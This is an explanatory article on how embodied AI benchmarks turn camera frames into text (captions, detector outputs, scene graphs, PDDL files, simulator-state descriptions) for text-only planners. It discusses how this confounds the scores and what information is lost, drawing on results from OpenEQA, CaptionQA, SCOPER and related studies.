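# Converting visual observations to text for text-only planners in embodied benchmarks

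## What a text-only planner's score measures in a visual environment

An embodied benchmark tests how well a model can act in a physical scene. The model controls an agent, usually a simulated robot in a simulated home, and gets an instruction such as "put a clean mug on the desk". At each step, it receives an image from the agent's camera and chooses an action. When the task ends, a program checks the room against the goal. Many of these benchmarks assume a native vision-language model (native VLM), which takes images as input. A language model without image input can take part only if a separate converter first describes each image in words. The language model is then called a text-only planner, and the two together form a text-converted pipeline. The pipeline gets a single score, so it is hard to tell how much of that score is due to the planner.

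### How an episode runs

*EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 tasks in a simulator. The simulator places the agent in a scene and stores its first camera image in a history. At every step, the model receives the task, the history and a list of permitted options, and picks one option: a movement, an interaction with an object or person, or an answer to a question. The simulator carries it out and returns new images, with a note on whether the action worked. The benchmark then checks a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the state of the simulated world, such as whether a drawer is open. The agent succeeds as soon as all of them hold, and fails if it answers wrongly or uses up its 24 steps. The main result is the success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the 19 models tested, reached 25.0%, while people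 who had never seen the tasks reached 97.3%.

A model's statements about its own success do not affect its score. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 870 household tasks, also scores the simulator's final state, but it requires the agent to decide when to stop. A model that completes a task without noticing and then runs out of steps may therefore fail. Wei, Fang and colleagues estimate that ending every episode when its goals were first met would have added at most 9.0 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Success rates from different benchmarks should therefore be compared with caution, even when no visual observations have been converted to text.

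The actions are mostly high-level. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls an action low-level if a robot can execute it directly ("move forward 0.1 m") and high-level if it stands for a sequence of such commands. For example, "find a HandTowel" stands for turning, scanning and moving closer. In SCOPER, all agents share one rule-based program to carry out high-level actions, so the model never controls a gripper directly. This suits a text-only planner, which only has to write the name of a skill and an object.

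The agent never sees the whole home at once. Walls and cupboard doors hide things, so it has to act on what it has seen so far. SCOPER relies heavily on this partial observation. The instruction "clean the dishware that needs cleaning" doesn't specify the dish or its state, so the agent has to spot a dirty plate in the frames it receives as it moves around. The test also runs as a closed loop, so each action changes what the agent observes next. For example, the agent gets an image of the inside of the fridge only if it opens the door. In a test on recorded video, by contrast, every model sees the same frames whatever it answers.

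Yang and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting without full sight of the state. At step t the world is in a state sₜ that the agent cannot read. The agent receives an image Iₜ and chooses its next action aₜ from the instruction L and the history so far,

hₜ = (a₀, I₁, …, aₜ₋₁, Iₜ).

The reward is 1 if the state satisfies L and 0 otherwise. Put a converter c between the camera and the planner, and the history becomes

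(a₀, c(I₁), …, aₜ₋₁, c(Iₜ)),

while the actions and the scoring rule stay as they were. A detail that c drops from an image is out of the planner's reach until some later action brings it back into view and c mentions it. The closed loop adds a complication. A different sentence in c(Iₜ) can lead to a different action and so to a different next image, which means that two planners with the same converter soon give it different pictures to describe. A converter's error rate on a fixed set of photographs is therefore only a rough guide to how often it will mislead a planner during an episode.

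### Why designers convert images to text

The simplest reason to convert visual observations to text is that it allows more models to be tested. *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*, an article by Cheng in the business outlet KrASIA, reports that in August 2026 the newest general-purpose models from three large Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent, were still mainly text-based. The developers' reasons were cost and timing, as visual data competes with code, mathematics and reasoning for a model's capacity during training.

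The list has since become shorter. DeepSeek's V4 Flash took only text, as Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026) noted, until an experimental version added images that August, and in September DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash with native visual understanding. Z.ai's flagship had not followed by then. The company's documentation page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, gives text as its only input. (SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support*, a dated list of open models, tags GLM-5.3 as multimodal, but the developer's own page is the better authority. The same list describes a smaller sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the first in the series to take images natively.)

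Two earlier models in the series, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.1, are also text-only. Willison (2026) is titled *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. OpenCode's *Compare AI models* shows that about 149,000 people used GLM-5.1 in that coding tool in the eight weeks to 21 August 2026. Fewer models now need a converter, but some of them are popular, and a benchmark that accepts only images excludes them.

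A designer may also want to test planning separately from perception. Four of the eleven earlier benchmarks that Yang and colleagues compare with their own give the agent no images. If the question is whether a model can put twenty steps in the right order, a failure to recognise a ladle is noise, and text removes it. Cheng, Tu and colleagues object that such benchmarks play down visual grounding and spatial reasoning, which an agent in a real room needs. Both positions seem right, but they concern different claims. A high score on text is evidence that a model plans well from an adequate description, but only weak evidence that it could run a robot.

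Higher image resolution generally makes a model more expensive to train and run. According to the KrASIA article, when a task needs only a few fields from a picture, a specialised reader may be cheaper than a large model that inspects the whole image repeatedly. This saving is harder to get in a closed loop, because the images do not exist until the agent acts, so nobody can caption them in advance.

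### One score, two components

A researcher in the same article says the modular approach is limited because, with an external vision tool, "you are still dealing with two models". S(c, p) denotes the success rate of planner p when converter c supplies its observations. A leaderboard row that names only the planner gives S(c, p) and p but not c, so the score can change under the same label if someone swaps the converter.

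This makes c a confound, a second factor that changes along with the one under study. If planner A runs with one captioner (a vision-language model that converts observations to prose) and planner B runs with another, the gap between their scores may come from the planners, the captioners or both.

SCOPER shows that a planner's score can depend heavily on its input. Wei and colleagues ran ten vision-language models on the same tasks with images, with black images, and with instruction-free captions, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote without being given the task. As a planner, Astra succeeded on 42.1% of the tasks with images, 14.1% with captions and 6.1% with black images, so a table that lists only the model's name doesn't show which input produced the score.

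Astra outperforms Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, when both receive the same kind of input. With images, Astra succeeds more than twice as often, and with captions it leads by 14.1% to 10.2%. But if a leaderboard compared Astra's caption score with Qwen's image score of 18.5%, Qwen would look like the better planner by more than four points, entirely because of the difference in input.

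Giving every text-only planner the same captioner removes the confound from comparisons among them, but the ranking holds only for that captioner. A planner that handles long text well might rank higher with a wordy captioner and lower with a terse one. Testing this requires a crossed design, in which every planner runs with every converter. Comparisons with native VLMs remain confounded because the pipeline and the VLM differ in both input and planner. Separating the converter's contribution to that gap from the planner's requires further runs.

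### Four input conditions

Experimenters study the two components by changing what the model observes while keeping the tasks, actions, step limit and scoring rule fixed. Four conditions recur in this literature.

| Condition | What the model receives | Score | What the condition holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | The camera frames | S(images, p) | One model both sees and plans, with no converter |
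| Captions | A captioner's prose in place of the frames | S(caption, p) | The planner, and also the captioner if all planners share one |
| State description | Text that a program generates from the simulator's true state | S(state, p) | The planner, and the truth of the text, since no perception takes place |
| Blind | Neither usable images nor descriptions of them | S(none, p) | The planner, and everything it gets besides observations, such as the instruction and the list of actions |

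The first row is always empty for a text-only planner. SCOPER's caption runs are useful here because all their models accept images, so the same p can be tested with both images and captions. The drop from 42.1% to 14.1% therefore cannot come from a change of planner. A model trained only on text might not lose as much, since it may have had more practice planning from descriptions.

The state description removes perception errors, but someone still chooses which true facts to include. SCOPER has no run that gives the planner only this description. Its "oracle perception" setting adds the true states and relations of every visible object to the images, so it measures how much those facts help a model that already has the images.

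Blind runs need the closest reading because benchmarks differ in how much other text they give the agent. In the household tasks that Yang and colleagues built on the older ALFRED dataset, the simulator reports in words whether an action was valid and may give the reason for a failure. When they removed this feedback on the basic tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 points and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8. SCOPER's executor returns only a message that the call has finished, even when it has rejected the call. An agent without images can therefore learn something about the room in the first benchmark by trying actions and reading the replies, but almost nothing that way in the second, so blind scores from the two would not measure the same thing.

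### Blame and credit in the wrong place

A reader who treats S(c, p) as a property of p alone can underestimate or overestimate the planner. Suppose a plate on the counter is dirty, but the caption mentions only "a counter with plates and a tap". A planner told to clean whatever needs cleaning finds nothing in the text that does, and stops. The benchmark attributes the failure to the planner, although no planner could have done better with that caption without looking again.

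Gaps of this sort seem to be common. *CaptionQA* (2025) measures how often a caption lacks the answer to a question about its image. In the embodied-AI part of the test, with a prompt that hinted at the relevant categories of detail, each of the 23 models produced captions that lacked the answer to more than half of the questions. The lowest share was 51.1%, and GPT-5's was 57.5%. The figures cover captioners from 2025 or earlier, and they are not rates of task failure, because a plan may not need the fact that a question covers. But they make it risky to assume that a planner had the information it needed.

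The opposite mistake is to credit the planner with the converter's work. Suppose the instruction is to make the kitchen safe, and the caption reads "the tap is running and the sink is about to overflow". The captioner has already identified the hazard and its urgency, so the planner only has to name the matching skill. A weak planner can therefore look observant, especially when the captions are task-aware, meaning that their author saw the task or knew what kinds of detail mattered.

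EmbodiedBench measures the effect of such outside help, though its models also see the images. In its robot-arm tasks, an object detector draws numbered boxes around the objects before the model sees the picture. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success rate on the basic tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 37.5% to 29.2%. That set has 48 tasks, so the differences are six tasks and four, and their exact size is uncertain. But the results table lists only GPT-4o's name beside its score, even though some of its successes depended on the detector.

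## Ways of turning an observation into text

In EmbodiedBench, the detector's boxes supplemented an image the model could already see. A text-only planner has only the converter's output, so the type of converter matters more. Designers mostly use four types, each with its own typical failures: captioners, object detectors, scene graphs (or formal planning descriptions, which are similar but stricter), and programs that read the simulator's state.

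### Captioners

A captioner takes a frame and a prompt, such as "describe this scene", and writes a few sentences that replace the image in the planner's input. This is the easiest converter to set up because any vision-language model can write captions. Prose can also describe almost anything, including a stain or a half-open drawer.

A caption can leave out details, as the CaptionQA results showed, and it can also be wrong about the details it includes. *LVLM-eHub* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave eight early vision-language models a low-resolution picture of a robot arm and a basketball. Several, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, mistook the arm for a human. A planner that gets only the caption can't check it against the picture.

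### Detectors and object memories

An object detector takes a frame and returns a list of labels, each with a box around the object and a confidence score. A short program then turns the list into text. Detectors are good at naming and locating objects, but they usually don't report an object's condition. They also tend to miss small or partly hidden objects, or to give them scores so low that the program discards them.

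A system can also store detections in a memory that lasts beyond one frame. *Embodied VideoAgent* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) detects the objects in each frame, then uses depth readings and the camera's position to locate each one in the room. If an object matches a stored one in appearance and location, the system updates the existing entry. Otherwise, it creates a new one. Each entry holds the object's category, state, position and relations to other objects.

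Every object's state starts as "normal" and changes only when the system perceives an action, such as someone picking up a can. A vision-language model then identifies which stored object the action affected, and a program edits the entry, for example to "in-hand". A plate that was already dirty when the camera first captured it would therefore enter the memory as "normal". The relations cover only "on" and "in" and their inverses, so the memory can't record that a plate is behind a pot. The agent could recover both facts with a tool that answers free-form questions about a frame, but only if the language model calls it.

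### Scene graphs and formal planning descriptions

A scene graph lists the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "plate_1 on counter_1". A scene-graph builder usually runs an object detector, then adds relations by comparing the objects' positions or querying a vision-language model. If the detector misses an object, the graph also omits all of that object's relations. If the builder fails to match two views of the same plate, the graph contains two plates.

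A formal planning description contains similar facts in a stricter grammar. The usual language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits the description into two files. The domain file defines the possible relations and actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects present, the initial facts, and the goal. A solver, an ordinary search program, reads both files and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

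A language model can then write the problem file and leave the planning to the solver. But the solver uses only the facts in the file. If the file omits a fact that a necessary action requires, the solver finds no plan, whereas a language model might have assumed the fact and continued planning.

### Programs that read the simulator's state

The last type of converter is a program that describes the state by filling in templates. It produces sentences such as "Plate_3 is on CounterTop_1" from the facts the designer has chosen to include.

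The choice of which objects to list can reveal much of the solution. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, built reference files for 150 household tasks from the simulated ALFRED environment, including only the objects and states that a solver needs to find the known plan. This is reasonable for grading the files that models wrote, as they did. But if a benchmark gave a planner the same list as its observation, the planner would never have to work out which objects matter.

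### One frame, several texts

In this invented example, the instruction is "put the apple on a plate", and the agent is already holding the apple. The camera frame shows a kitchen counter, a sink and a large pot, with a stained plate half hidden behind the pot.

| Converter | Text it might produce | Next action the text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner, brief | "A steel pot stands on a kitchen counter beside a sink." | Open a cupboard to look for a plate |
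| Captioner, detailed | "A steel pot stands on a counter beside a sink. Behind it is a white plate with dried sauce on it." | Put the apple down and wash the plate, or look for a clean one |
| Detector | "pot 0.97, sink 0.94, plate 0.46" | Put the apple on the plate (or look for one, if the program drops scores below 0.5) |
| Scene graph | "pot_1 on counter_1; plate_1 on counter_1; plate_1 state: normal" | Put the apple on plate_1 |
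| PDDL problem file | "(holding apple1) (on pot1 counter1) (on plate1 counter1)" | None, if placing the apple also requires the fact "(clear plate1)" |
| State program, visible objects | "Plate_1 is on CounterTop_1. Plate_1 is dirty." | Put the apple down and wash the plate, or look for a clean one |
| State program, whole room | The same, plus "Plate_2 is in Cabinet_3. Plate_2 is clean." | Open Cabinet_3 and use Plate_2 |

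A more accurate description doesn't always raise the success rate, because the score depends on how the benchmark checks the goal. If the benchmark accepts any plate, the scene graph leads to success in one step, although it is wrong about the plate's condition. With the more accurate detailed caption, the planner may take several extra steps to wash the plate and perhaps fail the episode. If the benchmark requires a clean plate, the scene graph leads to failure. The whole-room text has a different problem, since it reveals the contents of a closed cabinet, which no camera could have shown.

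### Settings that change the text

Two teams that both report using captions can still give their planners very different text. The most obvious reason is the choice of captioning model, but the prompt can also matter a lot. Xu and colleagues found that changing the prompt raised one model's CIDEr score on a standard dataset from 19.66 to 48.13. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Xu and colleagues also show sensible captions that score near zero, so the increase is better evidence that the wording changed than that the captions became more accurate.

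A prompt can also specify what the caption should include. He and colleagues required captions to cover the relevant objects, the number of each type, their spatial relations, and their task-related and visual properties. Such a prompt makes captions longer, so they are more likely to mention a half-hidden plate, but they also give the planner more irrelevant text.

When the agent has a recording instead of a single frame, converting it to text also requires choosing how many frames to caption. If too few are captioned, the text may omit a plate that was visible only between two captioned frames.

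Systems also differ in whether the captioner is given the task. SCOPER's captioner was not, and a later section covers experiments that vary this. The language model can also direct the conversion. In two of Xu and colleagues' visual reasoning tests, ChatGPT broke the main question into smaller ones and a vision-language model answered them from the image. This continued until ChatGPT was confident of an answer.

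The simplest way to handle successive descriptions during an episode is to append each one to the planner's context. Outdated statements then remain, such as "the apple is on the counter" after the agent has picked the apple up. Keeping only the latest description avoids this, but it also discards information about everything out of view.

Fan and colleagues' system overwrites an object's memory entry when something changes, but keeps separate logs of past actions and sightings with their times. The language model queries these records and receives only the ten best-matching entries, so a poor search can miss a fact that the system recorded.

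### Early tests and OpenEQA

*EmbodiedGPT* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one early use of captions for planning, in a comparison of its own vision-language model with Visual ChatGPT, which combines ChatGPT with separate vision models. According to the paper, a captioning model wrote dense captions of scenes from VirtualHome, a household simulator, and ChatGPT worked out a solution from them. In the illustrated example, Visual ChatGPT failed to find a coat hanger, which the paper attributes to its reliance on the captions. This is a single example from the developers of a competing model, so it shows one way a pipeline can fail but can't establish how often that happens.

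*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) made the first detailed comparison of converters. It contains 1,636 questions, such as "where did I leave my paper bag?", about more than 180 real homes and offices. In the main test, the agent gets a recorded tour of the place and answers in its own words. It takes no actions, so the test measures scene understanding rather than closed-loop planning.

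Majumdar and colleagues gave the same language models three kinds of text:

- **Frame captions:** LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, described 50 frames spread evenly through the tour.
- **ConceptGraphs:** This scene-graph builder detected objects, located them in 3D from depth and camera position, and used the original LLaVA to caption a cropped picture of each one.
- **Sparse Voxel Map:** This method works in a similar way, but it processes the detections differently and uses another captioner.

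A blind condition gave the models only the question. A separate model, GPT-4, graded each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a human answer. With σᵢ as the grade for question i and N as the number of questions, the overall score is

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ − 1)/4 × 100%.

An agent therefore scores 0 if all its answers are wrong and 100 if they are all right. The grades agreed closely with those of human judges (rank correlation 0.909).

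| What the language model received | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only (blind) | 33.5 | 28.3 |
| Frame captions | 43.6 | 36.8 |
| ConceptGraphs text | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| Sparse Voxel Map text | 38.9 | 34.3 |

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 49.6 with 50 frames, though only on a 500-question subset. People scored 86.8. Captions closed more than half the gap between GPT-4's blind score and GPT-4V's score, while ConceptGraphs text raised the blind score by only three points.

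Scene graphs did no better than captions even on spatial questions, which surprised Majumdar and colleagues because the graphs store locations explicitly. The graph format may not be the only reason, because ConceptGraphs also relied on an older captioner, the original LLaVA. When Xu and colleagues asked that model yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, it answered yes every time. A graph built from a better captioner's descriptions might have scored higher.

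The scores in the table, including the 43.6, also count some blind answers. The text-fed agents often declined to answer when the captions seemed insufficient, even when prompted to answer. The benchmark gives no credit for declining, so Majumdar and colleagues substituted the answer that the same language model had given blind. Text-fed agents based on GPT-4 declined up to 55% of the time, compared with at most 12% for GPT-4V and the LLaMA-2 agents.

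In a second version of the test, which used 557 of the questions, the agent explored a simulated copy of the home without regard to the question before answering, and the captioner described 75 frames. GPT-4 scored 38.1 with captions, slightly above its blind score of 35.5 on these questions. With either kind of scene-graph text, it scored about 34, slightly below the blind score, although differences this small are within the margin of error. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to longer histories full of irrelevant material, so adding frames does not always help.

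### The 2026 rerun

*SplatReasoner* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this comparison with newer language models and got a different result. It used 1,623 of the questions and again had LLaVA-1.5 caption 50 frames. Captions lowered the score of a closed OpenAI model from 34.8 to 24.1 but raised that of an open Qwen model from 29.4 to 31.7. Given three frames as images instead, the models scored 49.1 and 48.2, respectively.

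The closed model probably often declined to answer, and the rerun probably counted this as wrong instead of substituting a blind guess, since the same kind of captions are unlikely to have become so much less informative. If so, much of the gap between 43.6 and 24.1 comes from a scoring rule. Captions still compare poorly with images, since both models did far better with three images than with descriptions of fifty.

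The scene-graph and caption scores in the rerun's results table are also not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues could not rerun the two scene-graph methods because the code was not public, so they copied the original scores of 36.5 and 38.9 and listed them with a new caption score of 24.1. This makes scene graphs look much better than captions, although captions scored higher in the original experiment, where all three methods ran under the same rules.

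Kim and colleagues also found a task where text outperformed images. Their system has to choose the most useful of several views of a scene. A vision-language model answers the question from each view separately, and a language model then compares the written answers and picks a view. This method scored 50.5 on 184 questions, while comparing the images directly scored 47.1. The question set is small, and the text is quite unlike an instruction-free caption because the model writes it in answer to the question. Still, the result suggests that text can work well when it only has to include the facts relevant to one decision.

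### Writing the scene down for a solver

He et al. studied a stricter kind of conversion, in which a vision-language model writes a PDDL problem file and a solver does the planning. They tested GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B on three sets of problems. The first was a small existing set of simulated block-stacking tasks. The second had 102 stacking tasks with real blocks, which a robot arm's camera photographed from four viewpoints. The third was the set of 150 household tasks from ALFRED, with four to six images per task on average.

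Each model had to solve the tasks in six ways. In the baseline, it wrote the plan directly from the images. In the other five, it produced a problem file:

1. It wrote the file straight from the images.
2. It first wrote a detailed caption, then the file.
3. It first wrote a scene graph, then translated it into the file.
4. It listed the objects, a program generated every possible relation between them, and the model marked all of these true or false at once.
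5. It did the same, but judged each relation in a separate call.

Direct planning did badly on all three sets, and every method that used a solver did better. The intermediate text helped less consistently. Adding a caption raised the success rate by 0% to 24%, depending on the model. Qwen benefited, while GPT-5.2 did about as well or better when it wrote the file directly from the images. Checking every possible relation gave no advantage. He et al. conclude that writing out the scene first can compensate for weak perception, but that a stronger model may not need it.

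This doesn't show that a caption could replace the images, because the model in the caption method received the images again when it wrote the problem file. It could still pick up details that the caption had missed, which a text-only planner can't do.

The errors are more directly relevant to text-only planners. Every problem file was grammatically valid, but the files contained factual errors, and the models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. A typical file included the fact that a block was on the table but not that its top was clear, so the solver had no valid first action.

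The form of the intermediate text also affected which facts were missing. In one example with real blocks, the caption prompt led the model to describe whole stacks, and it got the blue, orange and purple stack right but the red and yellow one completely wrong. With the scene-graph prompt, the model went through the relations one at a time. It listed every block on the table but missed many facts about which blocks were on others and which were clear.

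## What descriptions leave out or get wrong

The problem files that He and colleagues examined omitted true facts more often than they included false ones. Prose captions also omit facts and include false ones, and a text-only planner can't tell from a fluent description that looking again would help.

### Omissions and false details

Descriptions of one frame from the game Minecraft show both omissions and errors. *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) tests how well models answer questions about an agent's past from stored images and text. One question asks what the player is holding while looking up through the leaves of a tree, and the answer is green seeds. GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B each described the frame without access to the question, and neither mentioned the seeds. Qwen also reported a wooden sign hanging in the branches, where the dataset's reference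 caption has only a log. Qwen's caption gives a text-only planner no indication that there are seeds to plant, and the planner might waste a step trying to read the sign.

Household tasks often depend on an object's state, such as whether it is dirty, open or switched on. A caption can name the object but omit its state. In another example from Kim and colleagues, crossed-out dates on a whiteboard show that someone is still revising a plan. GPT-4o-mini omitted the dates, while Qwen listed them but did not mention that they were crossed out. The dried sauce on the half-hidden plate is a similar detail.

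Spatial relations are also easy to lose. One question in *CaptionQA* asks how some black boxes on a bottom shelf relate to the papers there. The boxes are under the papers, so a robot would have to move the papers to reach them, but only 10% of the models wrote a caption that let a reader answer correctly. By contrast, every model's caption of another scene made clear that it was indoors.

Captions can fail to distinguish identical objects. If two successive captions each mention "a white plate", the planner can't tell whether the kitchen has one plate or two, or which it has already washed. An image contains clues, such as the plate's position relative to the sink, that a caption would have to state every time.

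Captions can omit changes between frames even when each caption is accurate. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a mug but drops it a hand's width to the left. A captioner that describes one frame at a time may write "a mug on a counter" both before and after, so nothing in the planner's input shows that anything happened.

False details can send the planner after something that doesn't exist or make it mistake one object for another. They may be harder to recover from than omissions, because a planner may decide to look for a mug the description leaves out but has no reason to check one that is wrongly described as clean.

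### One omission in a closed loop

In a test on fixed images, a missing detail costs one answer. In a closed loop, it can also spoil the observations that follow.

Suppose the instruction is "put the mug on the table", and the mug slips from the gripper as the robot picks it up. SCOPER includes such failures, and its executor reports only that the call has finished. The caption of the next frame describes the counter, a kettle and a toaster, but omits the mug. The planner treats the mug as held, sends the robot to the table and calls the skill for putting things down. Later captions can be accurate and still useless, because the camera is pointing at the table and the mug is on the counter. The planner may stop as if the task were complete, or search until it runs out of calls. When Wei and colleagues ran models without extra control software, every failed episode ended in one of these two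 ways.

Omissions add up quickly. If a task depends on n facts and the captions supply each one with probability q, the planner gets all of them with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.9, that is 59% for five facts and 35% for ten. This estimate is rough because it assumes that omissions are independent and that the planner gets one chance at each fact. In real episodes, the probability can be higher, since a later frame may supply what an earlier caption missed, or lower, since a wrong action can take the robot away from what it needed to see.

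### The data processing inequality

A result from information theory sets a limit on what any caption can achieve. Let s be the state of the scene, I the image and C = c(I) the caption that the converter c writes from it. The mutual information between two quantities, MI(s; I), is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. The data processing inequality states that if c uses nothing but the image, then

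MI(s; C) ≤ MI(s; I).

The proof takes two lines. The information that the image and caption carry together can be split up in either order:

MI(s; I) + MI(s; C | I) = MI(s; C) + MI(s; I | C).

The term MI(s; C | I) is what the caption adds for someone who already has the image. It is zero, because the caption came from the image alone. Therefore

MI(s; C) = MI(s; I) − MI(s; I | C).

The last term can't be negative. It measures the information lost in the caption, which is what a reader of the caption could still learn about the scene from the picture.

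For example, suppose a plate is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and the image shows clearly which it is. The image then gives one bit of information about the plate's state. A captioner that writes "a plate on a counter" in both cases passes on none of that information, while one that mentions the stain whenever there is one passes on the full bit, which is the most any captioner can convey about the plate's state.

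The inequality doesn't apply when the converter has sources besides the current frame. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) describes a captioner for robot tasks that could receive the robot's joint angles and the state of its end effector, the tool or gripper at the end of the arm. With these readings, the captions included directions and positions of movement, and their average length rose from about 25 to 35 words. Other such sources include depth readings, earlier frames and the simulator's state. If a benchmark compares a converter that has these sources with a native VLM that gets only the current frame, the converter's text may well contain more about the scene than the frame does.

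A captioner's general knowledge is not an extra source in this sense. The fact that kitchens usually have taps doesn't establish whether this tap is running. The task instruction is a borderline case. It may reveal something about the scene, but a native VLM also receives it, so a task-aware caption can't contain more information than the image and instruction combined.

The inequality also doesn't show which input a given model uses better. An ideal planner would never do worse with the image than with a caption, since it could write the caption itself. Real models may miss a fact in an image but use it correctly when they read it in a caption.

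Kim and colleagues have evidence of this. They selected 245 questions that an AI judge considered answerable from an agent's stored memory, and had Qwen3-VL-4B answer them with different versions of that memory:

| Visual part of the memory | Memories with enough information | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | not measured | 53.9% |
| Reference captions from the dataset | 100% | 75.6% |
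| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.3% | 48.6% |
| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 46.9% |

The reference captions score more than 20 points higher than the images, but the comparison favours them. The judge used those captions to select the questions, which is why they score 100% in the middle column. Some captions also seem to include information that isn't in the picture. The whiteboard caption gives the owner's name and the meaning of the crossed-out dates. Part of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from text being easier to read than images.

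The captions that models wrote from the images alone, without knowing the questions, are closer to what a text-only planner would get, and they lowered accuracy by 5.3 and 7.0 points. This drop is smaller than the middle column might suggest, given that about a third of the memories no longer had enough information. If all of Qwen's correct answers came from memories that were still sufficient, it correctly answered 72% of the questions about those memories with its own captions, compared with 53.9% of all questions with images. These figures fit a trade-off in which text is easier to use but contains less information, though the questions with sufficient memories may have been easier and some correct answers may have been guesses.

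### How much a caption preserves

*CaptionQA* (November 2025) tests whether a caption can replace its image. A vision-language model describes an image without seeing any questions. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone. Except on yes-or-no questions, it can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption".

The embodied-AI part has 9,274 questions about 200 images, which come from recordings of human activity, scans of rooms and robot datasets. Three OpenAI models wrote candidate questions. To remove those that need no image, the developers had Qwen2.5-72B answer each question ten times without a caption and discarded those where its accuracy exceeded a threshold slightly above chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the rest against the images, and people reviewed cases where the two models disagreed with each other or with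 the answer key.

These results cover five of the 24 captioners, mostly with the prompt "Describe this image in detail". The wrong-answer column is what is left after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| Captioner | Correct | Caption lacked the answer | Wrong | Lacked the answer, very short caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 57.9% |
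| Qwen3-VL-30B | 78.1% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 35.8% | 7.1% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.4% | 44.4% | 7.2% | 69.6% |

An earlier statement needs correcting, as the last column shows. The figures of 51.1% for the best captioner and 57.5% for GPT-5 come from the prompt that asked for a very short caption, not the one that hinted at categories of detail. With the hints, GPT-5's captions lacked the answer to only 13.1% of the questions.

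The five captioners differ greatly in how much they omit, but hardly at all in the share of wrong answers. Some wrong answers may not come from errors in the captions. The reader can misread a caption, it has to guess on yes-or-no questions, and about 5% of a small sample of the final questions were faulty. So omission is the bigger problem for these captioners, as it was in the problem files.

Longer captions help only up to a point. Going from about 20 words to more than 300 raised accuracy substantially, but asking for a "very long" caption changed it by less than two points in every category. Listing the categories to cover often lowered accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B's fell from 78.1% to 61.7%, although Claude's rose from 57.1% to 62.2%. *CaptionQA* attributes the losses to models copying the list's format and filling it in with brief phrases.

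The results by category are scores averaged over captioners. They differ from accuracies because a reader that declines to answer gets partial credit, about 0.3 points on a four-option question.

| Embodied-AI category | Mean score | Caption lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and task context | 82.5 | 18.1% |
| Function and meaning of objects | 78.4 | 23.9% |
| Spatial and environment context | 71.8 | 25.9% |
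| Sensor and robot body | 70.4 | 27.8% |
| Scene dynamics | 70.1 | 24.1% |
| Perception | 65.3 | 36.7% |

Perception is the weakest category and contains almost half of the questions. It covers the identity, colour, state and orientation of objects, whether one object is in or on another, and what the robot is touching. Without partial credit, readers answered only a little over half of these questions correctly. Captions were best at conveying the current activity, but a planner's instruction already provides part of that information.

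On the embodied-AI questions, GPT-5 scored 13.8 points higher answering from the images than Qwen2.5-72B did answering from GPT-5's captions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 29.1 points. All seven models in this comparison had their largest gap in this domain. The gaps reflect differences between the answering models as well as information lost in the captions. GPT-5 and Gemini also helped select the questions, which favours their scores with images.

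### Captions in a closed loop: SCOPER

SCOPER can show whether a missing detail ruins a task, which a question about a single image can't. Its 870 tasks run in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and ProcTHOR. Wei and colleagues averaged three runs of each of the ten models in each input condition. GPT-6 Astra wrote the instruction-free captions frame by frame, at a high reasoning setting. People solved 95.4% of the tasks with the normal images.

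| Planner | Images | Captions | Black images | Share of the image advantage that captions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1% (1st) | 14.1% (1st) | 6.1% | 22% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 27.7% (2nd) | 9.6% (4th) | 4.3% | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6% (3rd) | 10.5% (2nd) | 7.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5% (4th) | 10.2% (3rd) | 6.4% | 31% |

The last column shows the gain from captions as a fraction of the gain from real images, both measured against black images. Captions helped every model, but they gave these four only a fifth to a third of the gain from real images. The other six models succeeded on 2.6% to 8.5% of tasks with real images and 1.7% to 5.9% with captions.

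Gemini-3.8-flash fell from second place with images to fourth with captions. Captions raised its score by 5.3 points over black images, compared with 3.1 for InternVL, so the drop doesn't mean that it reads captions badly. InternVL finished ahead because it scored higher with black images. Less than one point, or about eight tasks, separates second place from fourth with captions, so the order of those three models is uncertain. However, Gemini clearly lost its six-point lead over InternVL.

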